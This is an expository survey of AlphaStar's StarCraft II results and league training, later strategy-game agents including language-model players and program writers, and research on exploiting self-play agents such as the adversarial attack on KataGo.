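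AlphaStar still differed from human players in that it could select any group of its units wherever they were, and it received facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. TLO wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that it now missed things when a lot was happening at once. He knows the game very well, but he was not an independent judge, because he had advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper.

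### On the ladder

DeepMind tested one agent for each race on the European server of Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. The matchmaking system chose opponents from players who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were playing AlphaStar. Blizzard had changed the selection of maps a few weeks earlier. Instead of retraining the agents, DeepMind used only the four of the seven current maps that they had been trained on. Human players may also exclude up to three maps.

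The imitation agents, which had not yet trained in the league, reached an average rating of 3,699. After 27 days in the league, the agents were in the top 0.5% of players. AlphaStar's anonymity broke down after 50 games of that second test, so DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts. After 44 days, the agents achieved these results:

| Agent | MMR | Players ranked below it | All games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
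|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the highest league. DeepMind calculated them with Blizzard's own model, in which a player who is rated d points higher wins with probability

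P ≈ Φ(d / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rating is the number that makes the observed wins and losses most likely. Thirty games leave a lot of uncertainty. A rough calculation from this formula gives a standard error of 130 to 155 points, so the Protoss agent's lead over the Terran agent could be due to chance. The main result is safer. A rating of 5,531, about 300 points below the Zerg agent's, would still be above 99.5% of players.

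### Why Grandmaster does not mean superhuman

Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to measure AlphaStar's strength in ordinary games, and they warn that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". People who played AlphaStar once, without knowing it was a program, had little reason to look for a weakness and no chance to exploit it again. In OpenAI's Arena, people knew they were playing a program and could play it repeatedly, and one team won ten games in a row. Visitors to Blizzard's convention in November 2019 queued to play AlphaStar, and *Take That, Humans!* describes them as getting "walloped", but these casual games were not a systematic search for weaknesses either.

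In single ladder games, weaker players did not beat AlphaStar unusually often. Its win rate against opponents at different ratings closely matched the predictions of Blizzard's formula, as did the win rates of strong human players.

AlphaStar was also not the best player on the server. About 90,000 players were ranked, so the percentiles in the table put roughly 60 people above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. The European server lacked much of the strongest competition, since Korean players had won every world championship before 2018.

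DeepMind checked its rating method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got a rating of 6,334, higher than the ratings of all three agents. By Blizzard's formula, a player with that rating would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. Vinyals and colleagues report no match between the final agents and a world champion.

Experts disagreed about how to describe the result. The AI researcher Jon Dodge called the performance superhuman. David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs StarCraft tournaments for programs and reviewed DeepMind's paper, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was not yet close to world-champion level. MaNa said he could still see weaknesses in its play, and another professional, Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, described a game that AlphaStar lost to an unusual army of only flying units.

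OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 with 17 of its 117 heroes. AlphaStar played StarCraft II with all its races and units, but dozens of people on one server played at a higher level.

### What each part of the training contributed

DeepMind trained many smaller versions of AlphaStar, with parts removed, to measure what each part contributed. These agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map and trained for 10 billion steps. At AlphaStar's usual 50,000 steps a second, that is about 2.3 days, compared with 44 days for the full league. By default, there were no exploiters, and the agent played half its games against itself and half against past versions chosen by PFSP.

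Each agent's rating comes from 11,000 games against a fixed group of test opponents. A program that never acts has a rating of 0, the "very easy" built-in bot has 418 and the elite bot has 603. The Elo formula here uses the number e ≈ 2.718 in place of 10:

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means an expected score of 73%, not the 91% of the usual scale.

The next table shows the effect of human data.

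| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| The same, with human plans to follow as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was much weaker than the "very easy" bot. The imitation network was useful during reinforcement learning as well as for initializing the agent. Reinforcement learning improved on the network by only 84 points when the agent was free to move away from human play, and adding a penalty for doing so gained another 380.

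A run of 2.3 days is too short to rule out an agent learning StarCraft without human data. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without recordings of human games, but it had a shaped reward and ten months of training.

Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. At each point in training, DeepMind found the past version that the agent beat least often. The last column shows the agent's average win rate against these versions.

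| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Vinyals and colleagues conclude that self-play does not work well on its own. The results support this for forgetting, since the self-play agent usually lost most of its games against at least one past version. They hardly support it for overall strength, because the 21-point gap amounts to only one or two games in a hundred. PFSP alone was 267 points weaker than PFSP combined with self-play. Over this short period, most of the improvement came from games against the current self, and games against past versions mainly prevented forgetting.

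Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The 284-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the agent trained without exploiters. With the same two additions, a measure of how well the whole league does against other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

It is not clear how much of this came from the exploiters' special goals. If every agent trained for 10 billion steps, the leagues with exploiters also used more computation and produced more opponents. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, so practice against similar agents may have helped on this test in particular.

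DeepMind tested the learning methods against a fixed group of ten league exploiters, so that changing opponents could not affect the comparison. An agent with V-trace alone won 49% of its games. This rose to 73% when TD(λ) trained the value function, and to 82% with UPGO. Removing the opponent's observations from the value function's input had a larger effect, reducing the win rate from 82% to 22%.

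The design of the network mattered too. A basic network trained only by imitation won none of its games against the elite bot. Its win rate rose to 7% when it could choose its own delays, then to 36% with the pointer network, 71% with the transformer and 87% with the scatter connections.

The large number of games makes each rating precise, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs. A method that speeds up the first two days of training may matter less after 44 days, while forgetting could become a bigger problem as the number of past versions grows.

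### Did the full league go round in circles?

At each point in training, DeepMind calculated a Nash equilibrium mixture of all the league's players, and most of the weight was on recent ones. For example, one agent entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely surpassed it. This suggests that the league kept improving as training continued, because older players would have kept returning to the mixture if the league had been cycling through the same strategies.

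The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. But the exploiters may have struggled because each one restarted from the imitation network and had limited time to learn, so its task became harder as the main agents improved, even if those agents still had weaknesses.

DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 strategies that were not in the league, such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds armed towers near the enemy base. As training went on, the main agents won most of their 160 games against more of these opponents. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the main text and the graph's axis support this reading.) DeepMind had trained these opponents to follow human plans, which were also part of the main agents' training. The test therefore shows better play against new versions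 of human strategies, but it does not cover strategies that people had never tried.

The league's roughly 900 players form 121 million groups of three. With exploiters included, about 3,000,000 of these groups, or 2.5%, were strategy cycles. The share would be 25% if a coin toss decided which player was stronger in each pair. The main agents alone had about 200 cycles, which is about 0.005% of their groups if they made up a third of the league. The true shares are somewhat higher because DeepMind's 70% threshold left out weaker cycles. Even so, most of the league could be ranked by strength.

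### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give an exact way to separate the two. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that player v beats player w, minus one half. They prove that it can always be split into

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

The function f gives each player a skill rating. The cyclic part c averages zero over all opponents, so a player who gains from it against some opponents loses as much against others. If the average skill is set to zero, f(v) is v's average result.

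Suppose a main agent beats an old agent in 90% of games, the old agent beats an exploiter in 60%, and the exploiter beats the main agent in 60%. Counting each player's result against itself as zero, the main agent's skill is

(0.4 − 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.1.

The exploiter's skill is 0 and the old agent's is −0.1.

| Pairing | Result, φ | Difference in skill | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent against old agent | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
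| Old agent against exploiter | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Exploiter against main agent | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the favored agent has a 70% chance of winning. The main agent has the highest skill score of the three but still loses to the exploiter. These numbers depend on which agents are in the group, and the main agent's skill score would be lower in a league with more exploiters.

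Plain self-play works well when the cyclic part is small, because a player that beats the latest version then usually beats the earlier ones too. To show the opposite case, Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game. Each player is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

The best response to any point away from the centre is on the edge, a quarter turn clockwise. Four best responses in a row lead back to the starting direction, so self-play circles forever. The centre ties with every point and is the equilibrium.

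When there is no single best player, Balduzzi and colleagues compare whole populations. Relative population performance is the expected result when each population plays its equilibrium mixture of players against the other's. Adding a player can never lower a population's score, since the mixture can give that player zero weight. Vinyals and colleagues used this measure to compare leagues with and without exploiters.

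Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a training method that seems to contradict AlphaStar's. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against members that it already beats or ties with, and so builds on its strengths. In two games about dividing limited resources, this method produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious self-play or training against the equilibrium. AlphaStar's PFSP instead gives a main agent more games against opponents it loses to.

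The two methods have different goals. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and a population whose members all train this way loses variety. In the disc game, the members all move towards the centre. This is bad for a population that should contain many strategies, but good for a single agent facing unknown people, because nobody can beat the centre. AlphaStar's league relied mainly on the exploiters for variety.

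Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player that seems inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper seems the best choice if scissors is missing. The league equilibrium's weight on AlphaStar's recent players is therefore evidence only about the strategies the league had found, and an undiscovered strategy could still beat the newest agents.

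### Are cycles widest at middling skill?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies of games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). Few strategies lose to everything and few are close to perfect, but many different styles between these extremes counter one another.

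To measure the width, the researchers calculate the equilibrium of a table of results and put the strategies it uses into the first cluster. They then remove these strategies and repeat the process with the rest. If the table contains rock, paper, scissors and always resigning, the first cluster contains rock, paper and scissors, and the second contains only resigning.

Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 search programs of different strengths for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. Some of the programs tried to lose. In all eight games, the clusters were largest at medium strength. In two games from game theory, stronger play instead required larger mixtures. These were Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and a simple form of poker with three cards.

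They also prove that very long cycles exist. Imagine strategies that begin by signalling an identification number through harmless moves. Each player reads the other's number and looks up who is supposed to win, and the loser gives up. If both players can send n bits before the result is decided, 2ⁿ such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, at 60 actions a second, allow for

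60 × 600 = 36,000 bits.

No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof reveals little about cycles between good players.

The width of the top affects how many kinds of opponent an agent needs in training. If a pool of opponents contains a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats the entire pool must belong to a better cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues tested pools of different sizes on their sampled games. They repeatedly replaced the oldest strategy in the pool with the weakest one that beat the pool on average. With small pools, the process kept cycling through strategies, but above a certain size it almost always reached the best ones. If StarCraft has this shape, human data helped AlphaStar partly because its agents started above the widest part and needed fewer kinds of opponent.

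When Czarnecki and colleagues applied their method to AlphaStar's league, the result looked like a spinning top. They warn that this is the shape of the league and not necessarily that of StarCraft. The bottom is narrow because all later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, which therefore lost to almost everyone. With a more even sample of weak strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues would expect a cone that is wide at the bottom.

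The evidence for a narrow top is similarly ambiguous. The main agents were strong and formed few cycles, as expected if the top is narrow. But they had also trained to beat all their predecessors, while the exploiters had trained to find specialised attacks. We therefore can't tell from the counts whether strength or the training goal reduced the cycles.

Other evidence counts against a very narrow top. The agent trained only by self-play was rated 1,519, far above the imitation agent's 936, yet it typically still lost to one of its past versions. Some cycling therefore continued well above the level of an average human player. StarCraft players, like players of poker and Colonel Blotto, also have to commit themselves before they know what the opponent is doing. The best players may need to vary their openings to avoid being predictable, in which case the top would not narrow to a single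 strategy.

The ladder results cannot settle the question, because the win rates that Blizzard's formula predicted well were averages over many opponents, which can hide cycles. A better test would be to train several leagues separately and have their strongest main agents play one another. These agents would be about equally skilled but would not have trained to beat each other, so a lack of cycles among them would be much stronger evidence for a narrow top.

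## Strategy-game agents after AlphaStar: smaller leagues, plain self-play and programs written by language models

DeepMind's experiments with reduced versions of AlphaStar lasted only about two days each, so they could not show which parts of the training an agent needs to reach the top level. Later projects gave partial answers, mostly because they lacked the resources for the full setup of human replays, a league of twelve agents and 44 days on 384 TPUs, and had to train with less. The league was an obvious part to reduce because, as Zhang and colleagues note, its three types of agent greatly increase the resources needed for training.

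### Exploiters that keep what they have learned

In 2020, a team at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar on a smaller scale, for games between two Zerg players on one map. The team's paper, *TStarBot-X*, reports that AlphaStar's league processed data about 30 times as fast as their own. AlphaStar's training periods would have taken the team too long, so they cut them to between 12 and 24 hours, with about 1/26 as many steps.

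The shorter periods caused a new problem because Tencent's exploiters could not become a threat to the main agent as quickly as AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's main exploiters returned to the imitation network after every period and could threaten the main agent again within a day. Tencent's imitation network was also weaker, sometimes losing to players in Platinum, while AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, the next league up. In several attempts with only AlphaStar's types of agent, Tencent's main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

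The team's main remedy was to let new exploiters continue training from earlier ones. At the beginning of a period, an "adaptive evolutionary exploiter" is initialized from an earlier exploiter that beats the main agent in 20% to 50% of games and that no other exploiter has continued yet. If several qualify, the one closest to 50% is used, and if none do, the new exploiter starts from an imitation network. For example, if three earlier exploiters win 48%, 40% and 70% of their games against the main agent, the new exploiter continues the first. The third is already strong enough for the main agent to learn from playing it, so it stays in the league as an opponent and needs no further training for now.

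To add variety, the team also trained six imitation networks on replays that featured a particular unit or tactic, such as an early attack with workers, and used them as starting points for some of the exploiters. Hand-written rules steered the main agent towards a few standard replies, such as constructing a building that produces anti-air units once it had seen enemy flyers. In the last 15 days, a further penalty kept the main agent's first four minutes of play close to that of its version from about 12 hours earlier.

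In week-long comparisons with a copy of AlphaStar's league, the new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger but improved the league as a whole only slightly. The new penalty helped the most, and the rules helped a little. These runs cover only early training, as DeepMind's did.

After 47 to 57 days of training, the agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1. The conditions favored the agent, since both Master players normally play other races and it did not have to move a camera. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was poor at multitasking. The results still show that a league can produce a strong agent on far less hardware, provided that its exploiters can keep up with the main agent.

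### Exploiters with a plan

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time, either because the main agents had fewer weaknesses or because the exploiters could no longer find them. Huang, Wu and colleagues, also at Tencent, found evidence for the second explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss against Protoss on one map. The exploiters in this league also became less successful, yet after ten days the main agent won only 1% of games against the hardest opponent the researchers could find for it.

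Their own system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a human plan to follow, which narrows the search. Whenever an exploiter resets, it becomes one of three kinds:

- **Ordinary exploiters** (20%) search freely, as in AlphaStar.
- **Exploitative exploiters** (30%) start from the current main agent and practise one of the plans with which it wins most often. They look for better execution of a good strategy.
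- **Explorative exploiters** (50%) start from the imitation network and practise a plan that the main agent carries out badly. They look for strategies that the league has neglected.

AlphaStar's reward for following a plan did not work well for unusual plans. If the plan is gateway, assimilator, stargate, void ray, and the agent builds a stalker instead of the stargate, the edit distance is only 1, so the agent loses little reward for leaving out the building the strategy depends on. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters get credit only for the items before the first mistake, two in this case, and a second training signal makes the missing building more likely next time. Huang and colleagues tested six rare plans. The exploiter never learned to complete any of them in order with AlphaStar's reward, but with the new method it produced the last item 50% to 80% of the time once the earlier ones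 were in place.

The other change concerns hidden information. A separate network, trained on human replays, guesses what the opponent owns, what it is researching and where its important buildings stand. The agent receives this network's internal summary as an input. It also earns a reward for scouting, which depends on the error

H = −Σ log P(correct answer to question i).

If scouting raises the probability of the correct answer to one question from 25% to 50%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.69 and the agent receives a reward of 0.69. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward equal to the largest fall in H. A rise in H brings no penalty, because the opponent becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. With both additions, the rebuilt AlphaStar's win rate against an agent that specialised in stalkers rose from 22% to 52%. Its win rate against three other specialists rose by 6 to 10 percentage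 points.

The table compares the sizes of the three StarCraft II leagues. Some of ROA-Star's figures are multiples of those Huang and colleagues give for one agent.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | three races, four maps | Zerg only, one map | Protoss only, one map |
| Learning agents | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Chips for neural networks | 384 TPUs | 144 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
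| Processor cores | 50,400 | 13,440 | 18,400 |
| Games at a time | 192,000 | 6,720 | 9,600 |
| Days of training | 44 | 57 | 50 |

Huang and colleagues write that ROA-Star needed orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar. The difference per agent is smaller. ROA-Star's main agent trained on 44 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for each of AlphaStar's. The two systems used similar numbers of processor cores per agent. Most of the remaining saving came from training one race instead of three.

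In a tournament among all the models from both leagues after ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won 84% of its games on average and at least 44% against every opponent. The rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent averaged 70%, but its lowest win rate against any opponent was 1%. The comparison is fair in terms of hardware, which was the same for both leagues. However, DeepMind's original agents trained more than four times as long on far more data, and they may not have had a weakness this severe.

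ROA-Star's tests against people were harder than AlphaStar's. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against it in two sessions a week apart. They could study replays between games, and two of them chose to be paid by results. ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 2–1.

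The agent won 32 of 60 games, which suggests it was about level with strong professionals in one kind of match on one map, not superhuman as Huang and colleagues claim. Its win rate started high and fell as the players learned how it played. Huang and colleagues take its final win rate of 50% or more as a sign that nobody found a reliable way to beat it, but each player played only 20 games, too few to tell whether the decline had stopped.

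### Rewards from the opponent's own forecast

An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses gets no useful signal until it starts to win. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it an extra one. The exploiter's opponent is a frozen copy of the main agent, and this copy contains a forecast of its own results. In a zero-sum game, whatever is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter, so the forecast can serve as a reward with its sign reversed:

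r′ₜ = rₜ − αγ · max Q(sₜ₊₁, a).

Here Q is the main agent's estimate of how well each of its possible actions a would turn out, and α is a small weight. The extra term applies only until the game ends. The researchers subtract a constant so that the term is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter might prolong a winning position to keep collecting rewards.

The weight has to be small because the forecast can be wrong. The main agent learned it from earlier opponents, and a new trick may work because the forecast misses the danger. In Connect Four, Bairamian and colleagues used an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on this opponent's forecasts lost most of its games, while one that gave them a weight of 0.01 learned faster than one that did not use them.

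The main test was *For Honor*, a commercial game of sword duels from Ubisoft, where several of the researchers work. Developers change such a game almost daily, so a league that needs weeks of training is of little use to them. The experiment ran the duels on one machine and used two GPUs, with no human data and no league exploiters. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In each of three runs, the league with the new reward produced 11 successful exploiters in 24 hours. Leagues that rewarded exploiters for landing hits or for avoiding them produced at most nine, and the league with rewards only for winning and losing produced fewer.

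The main agents played 1,000 duels against each other, and the one from the new method beat the others in 66% to 80% of duels. However, exploiters that are easier to produce may not be the most useful training opponents. Exploiters with a reward for avoiding hits succeeded more often than those without any extra reward, yet the main agent that trained against them lost 67% of its duels against the main agent from the plain league.

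The advantage also shrank with time. In a 100-hour run, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 for the plain one. Each comparison between main agents used only the best of three runs, and none involved human players, so it is unclear how much the method would help in a league the size of AlphaStar's.

### Generals.io without a league

All of these projects kept exploiters. Straka and colleagues trained a Generals.io agent without exploiters, old opponents, human replays or a shaped reward, and it became the game's strongest player. A year earlier, two of the researchers had built a weaker agent using several of these aids.

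Generals.io is a browser game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player starts with one cell, the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Each turn lasts half a second, and both players may move soldiers from one cell to a neighbouring one. When armies meet, they cancel out one for one. Generals and castles each produce a soldier every second turn, and every 50 turns each ordinary cell produces one for its owner. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 soldiers, which leaves a player weaker at first but stronger later. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has.

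The agent is a transformer with 15 million parameters. It trained with PPO for a week on four GPUs, always against its current self. It then played on the public one-on-one ladder for two months in the spring of 2026 without further training, where it was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Counting games up to 20 September, it beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. The first of them had 256 games in which to look for a weakness and won 26% of them, which is some evidence that the agent is robust.

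Straka and colleagues found two cheap additions useful. One is to play with an average of the network's parameters instead of the newest ones. After each iteration, the average changes by

θ̄ₜ = 0.999 · θ̄ₜ₋₁ + 0.001 · θₜ,

where θₜ are the latest parameters. Training itself continues with θₜ.

An average of an agent's successive versions can play better than the latest one, as in fictitious play. The comparison is inexact for neural networks, because averaging their parameters is not the same as averaging their strategies. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average smooths out abrupt changes and preserves replies to opponents that the newest version no longer faces.

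In three large runs, the average was weaker than the newest version at first because it still contained much of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 it was ahead at every check, with a mean lead of 65 Elo points. By iteration 39,000 the lead had fallen to 32 points, an expected score of about 55%. The average played only the newest version from its own run, so these games do not test whether it copes better with unfamiliar opponents.

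The other addition is to discard most of the data. Once one player has a crushing lead, almost any move leads to the same result, so its estimated advantage is close to zero. The researchers therefore ranked the moves in each batch by the size of their advantage, positive or negative, and trained on the top quarter. This cut an iteration from about 20 seconds to 9. In 24-hour runs, agents trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points above those trained on all of them. Both groups learned about equally fast per game, so the gain came mainly from fitting more iterations into a day. Keeping only a quarter was somewhat risky. Three of the five agents trained this way were the best in the comparison, but another finished below every agent trained on all the data.

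### The game, the computation or the algorithm?

The earlier agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), trained first on 16,320 games by strong human players. It then trained by self-play against its three most recent versions, with a shaped reward for land, soldiers and castles. It reached the top 25 of the ladder but won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

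At that scale, every aid helped. The self-play agent beat the imitation network in 69% of games, the agent with the shaped reward added beat the self-play agent in 72%, and the agent with the three past versions also added beat the shaped-reward agent in 70%. With self-play alone, the agent had attacked constantly, and experienced players could fend it off. A year later, the new agent used none of these aids and beat the old one 22–1, losing once because of a failed connection.

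The old agent trained for 36 hours on one GPU. The new one used nearly 19 times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips, with a much faster simulator and a different network. The two projects suggest that past opponents and human data can make up for a shortage of experience, and that the new agent had enough experience without them. They therefore do not show that either had been useless to the old agent.

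Computation therefore partly explains the contrast with StarCraft II, though the figure of four GPUs understates how much the new agent practised. It played about 40 billion turns in training, or roughly 55 million games at the average length of 730 turns. *TStarBot-X* reports 25.7 million games for its entire league, which ran for eight weeks on 144 GPUs. Generals.io is so simple to simulate that an agent can play a very large number of games on little hardware.

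Generals.io also differs from StarCraft II in other ways that matter for exploration. A move is one of at most 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761 options, against about 10²⁶ in StarCraft II. The game has one kind of soldier and no technology, so nothing in it really corresponds to the long series of purchases in DeepMind's example of a switch to flying units. The closest equivalent is capturing a castle, which takes a single attack. Beginner agents also learned to win because training started with the two generals close together. In StarCraft II, moving the bases closer would make early attacks easier to discover but would not teach an agent to build an air force.

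The algorithm seems to matter least. OpenAI Five had already used PPO, and the two additions improve PPO without changing how it works. Straka and colleagues also point to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, in which another team reached superhuman play with a single policy-gradient learner. Well-tuned self-play has been enough to beat the best human players in both games.

It is still unclear whether a league would have made the Generals.io agent better, because Straka and colleagues trained neither a league for comparison nor an exploiter against their agent. In StarCraft II, the missing experiment is plain self-play from the imitation network for weeks rather than two days. In DeepMind's two-day runs, plain self-play produced agents nearly as strong as those from training that included past opponents, but more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions. The case for a league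 in StarCraft II now rests more on preventing such weaknesses than on reaching a high rating.

### Language models as players

A language model learns a good deal about StarCraft II from text, so it could in principle choose a sensible strategy without playing millions of games. Wu and Hu (2026) tested such a player, EpicStar, in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*. The model receives a description of the game and chooses from 72 commands, such as training a stalker or attacking. A program carries out the commands, so the model never has to control individual units.

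EpicStar played Protoss against the game's built-in Zerg program. It won 75% of its games at difficulty level 5 of 10 with GPT-4 Turbo, and 30% at level 6 with GPT-4o mini. An earlier method had won 60% at level 5 and 8% at level 6, though the level 6 result used the older GPT-3.5. Wu and Hu ran their experiments in early 2025, with models that are now several generations old.

The language models also account for only part of EpicStar's results. The agent has a memory of 4,592 moments from five games that a rule-based program had won, and it often reuses the action from the most similar moment. When Wu and Hu removed the model's suggestions and left only this memory, the agent still won 60% of its games at level 5, compared with 67.5% for the full system with GPT-4o mini, a difference of three wins in 40 games. The model made more difference at level 6, where the full system won 30% of its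 games and the memory-only version won 17.5%.

### Language models as programmers

Newer models do much better when they write a program that plays for them. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to its low-level interface and an empty file. Each agent worked alone in one session, knew of no time limit, and decided what to test. The finished Python program played 16 games on unfamiliar maps without the model's help.

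The opponents were again the built-in programs. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games at "Elite", the strongest level that plays by the normal rules. Those written by its successor, Claude Fable 5, won 59% of their games at that level. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played 16 games each there and won 12, 16 and 16. At "Cheater: Insane", where the built-in program gets unfair advantages, Fable 5's programs lost every game, while Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12.

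The agents improved their programs by investigating individual games. In one case, a program won just before the time limit, and the agent replayed the game with extra logging to find out why it took so long. The program had no record of any enemy building, and its army was wandering. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the next attempt took 67% fewer steps. A policy gradient would have needed many games to find such a fix, because it learns from the result without diagnosing the cause.

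But these agents developed their programs against a fixed opponent, and some of the programs did poorly against a different one. The programs Astra wrote to beat Elite won at most one of six games at Cheater: Insane. The best program written for Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. All ten levels, though, belong to the same family of scripts, and none of them adapts to a program that keeps beating it, whereas in self-play an agent's opponents learn to exploit its habits.

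As far as anyone has measured, the gap to professional play is still large. Wu and Hu's rough conversion places Elite at the bottom of the Gold league and Cheater: Insane at the bottom of Platinum, three leagues below Grandmaster. AlphaStar's imitation network, before any self-play, already beat the Elite program in 96% of games and was better than about 84% of human players. A program that wins every game at Cheater: Insane may be much stronger than a Platinum player, but results against built-in opponents can't measure how much stronger. Huang and Xiao did not test the programs against people, and Wu and Hu did not test EpicStar against them either.

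## Searching for the weaknesses of agents trained by self-play

An agent that beats almost everyone it meets can still have a serious weakness. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 tries a strategy that always beats it. The agent's win rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points, and there is a 48% chance that nobody tries the strategy in 7,257 games, the number played in OpenAI's Arena. But anyone who learns of the strategy can win every game. Exploitability depends on how an agent does against the opponent best able to beat it, so it can be high even when the agent wins almost every game against the strategies people usually choose.

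People found weaknesses by hand in OpenAI's one-on-one bot and, during the Arena, in OpenAI Five. Researchers have also trained programs to search for them, most thoroughly in the Go program KataGo.

### Estimating exploitability

Let u(b, π) be the average result of opponent b against policy π, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The exploitability of π is

max over all b of u(b, π) − v,

where v is the value of the game. If the players take each side equally often, v is 0.

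Nobody can compute this maximum in a game as large as Go, Dota 2 or StarCraft II. Researchers instead freeze the agent, train an opponent to beat it, and measure how well that opponent does. The best possible opponent does at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the trained opponent wins 97% of its games, its average result is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, and the exploitability is between 0.94 and 1. If it wins half its games or fewer, the researchers learn little, because a copy of the agent would also win half. The agent may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

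Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2019, in *Adversarial Policies*, using it against simulated humanoids from Bansal and colleagues' experiments. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an attacker in such simulations can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. The humanoids played below human level, so a stronger agent might not have had such weaknesses.

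### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and predicts the result, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. The 2022 version was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and far stronger than any human with 4,096 visits a move.

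Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Their attacker started as a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The untrained attacker would have lost every game against the newest version, so it first faced an early one. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

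The first successful attack took 20 days of computing on one GPU, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In Go, the game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while a few stray enemy stones still stood in its territory, and under the rules it used, that territory then did not count. The attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

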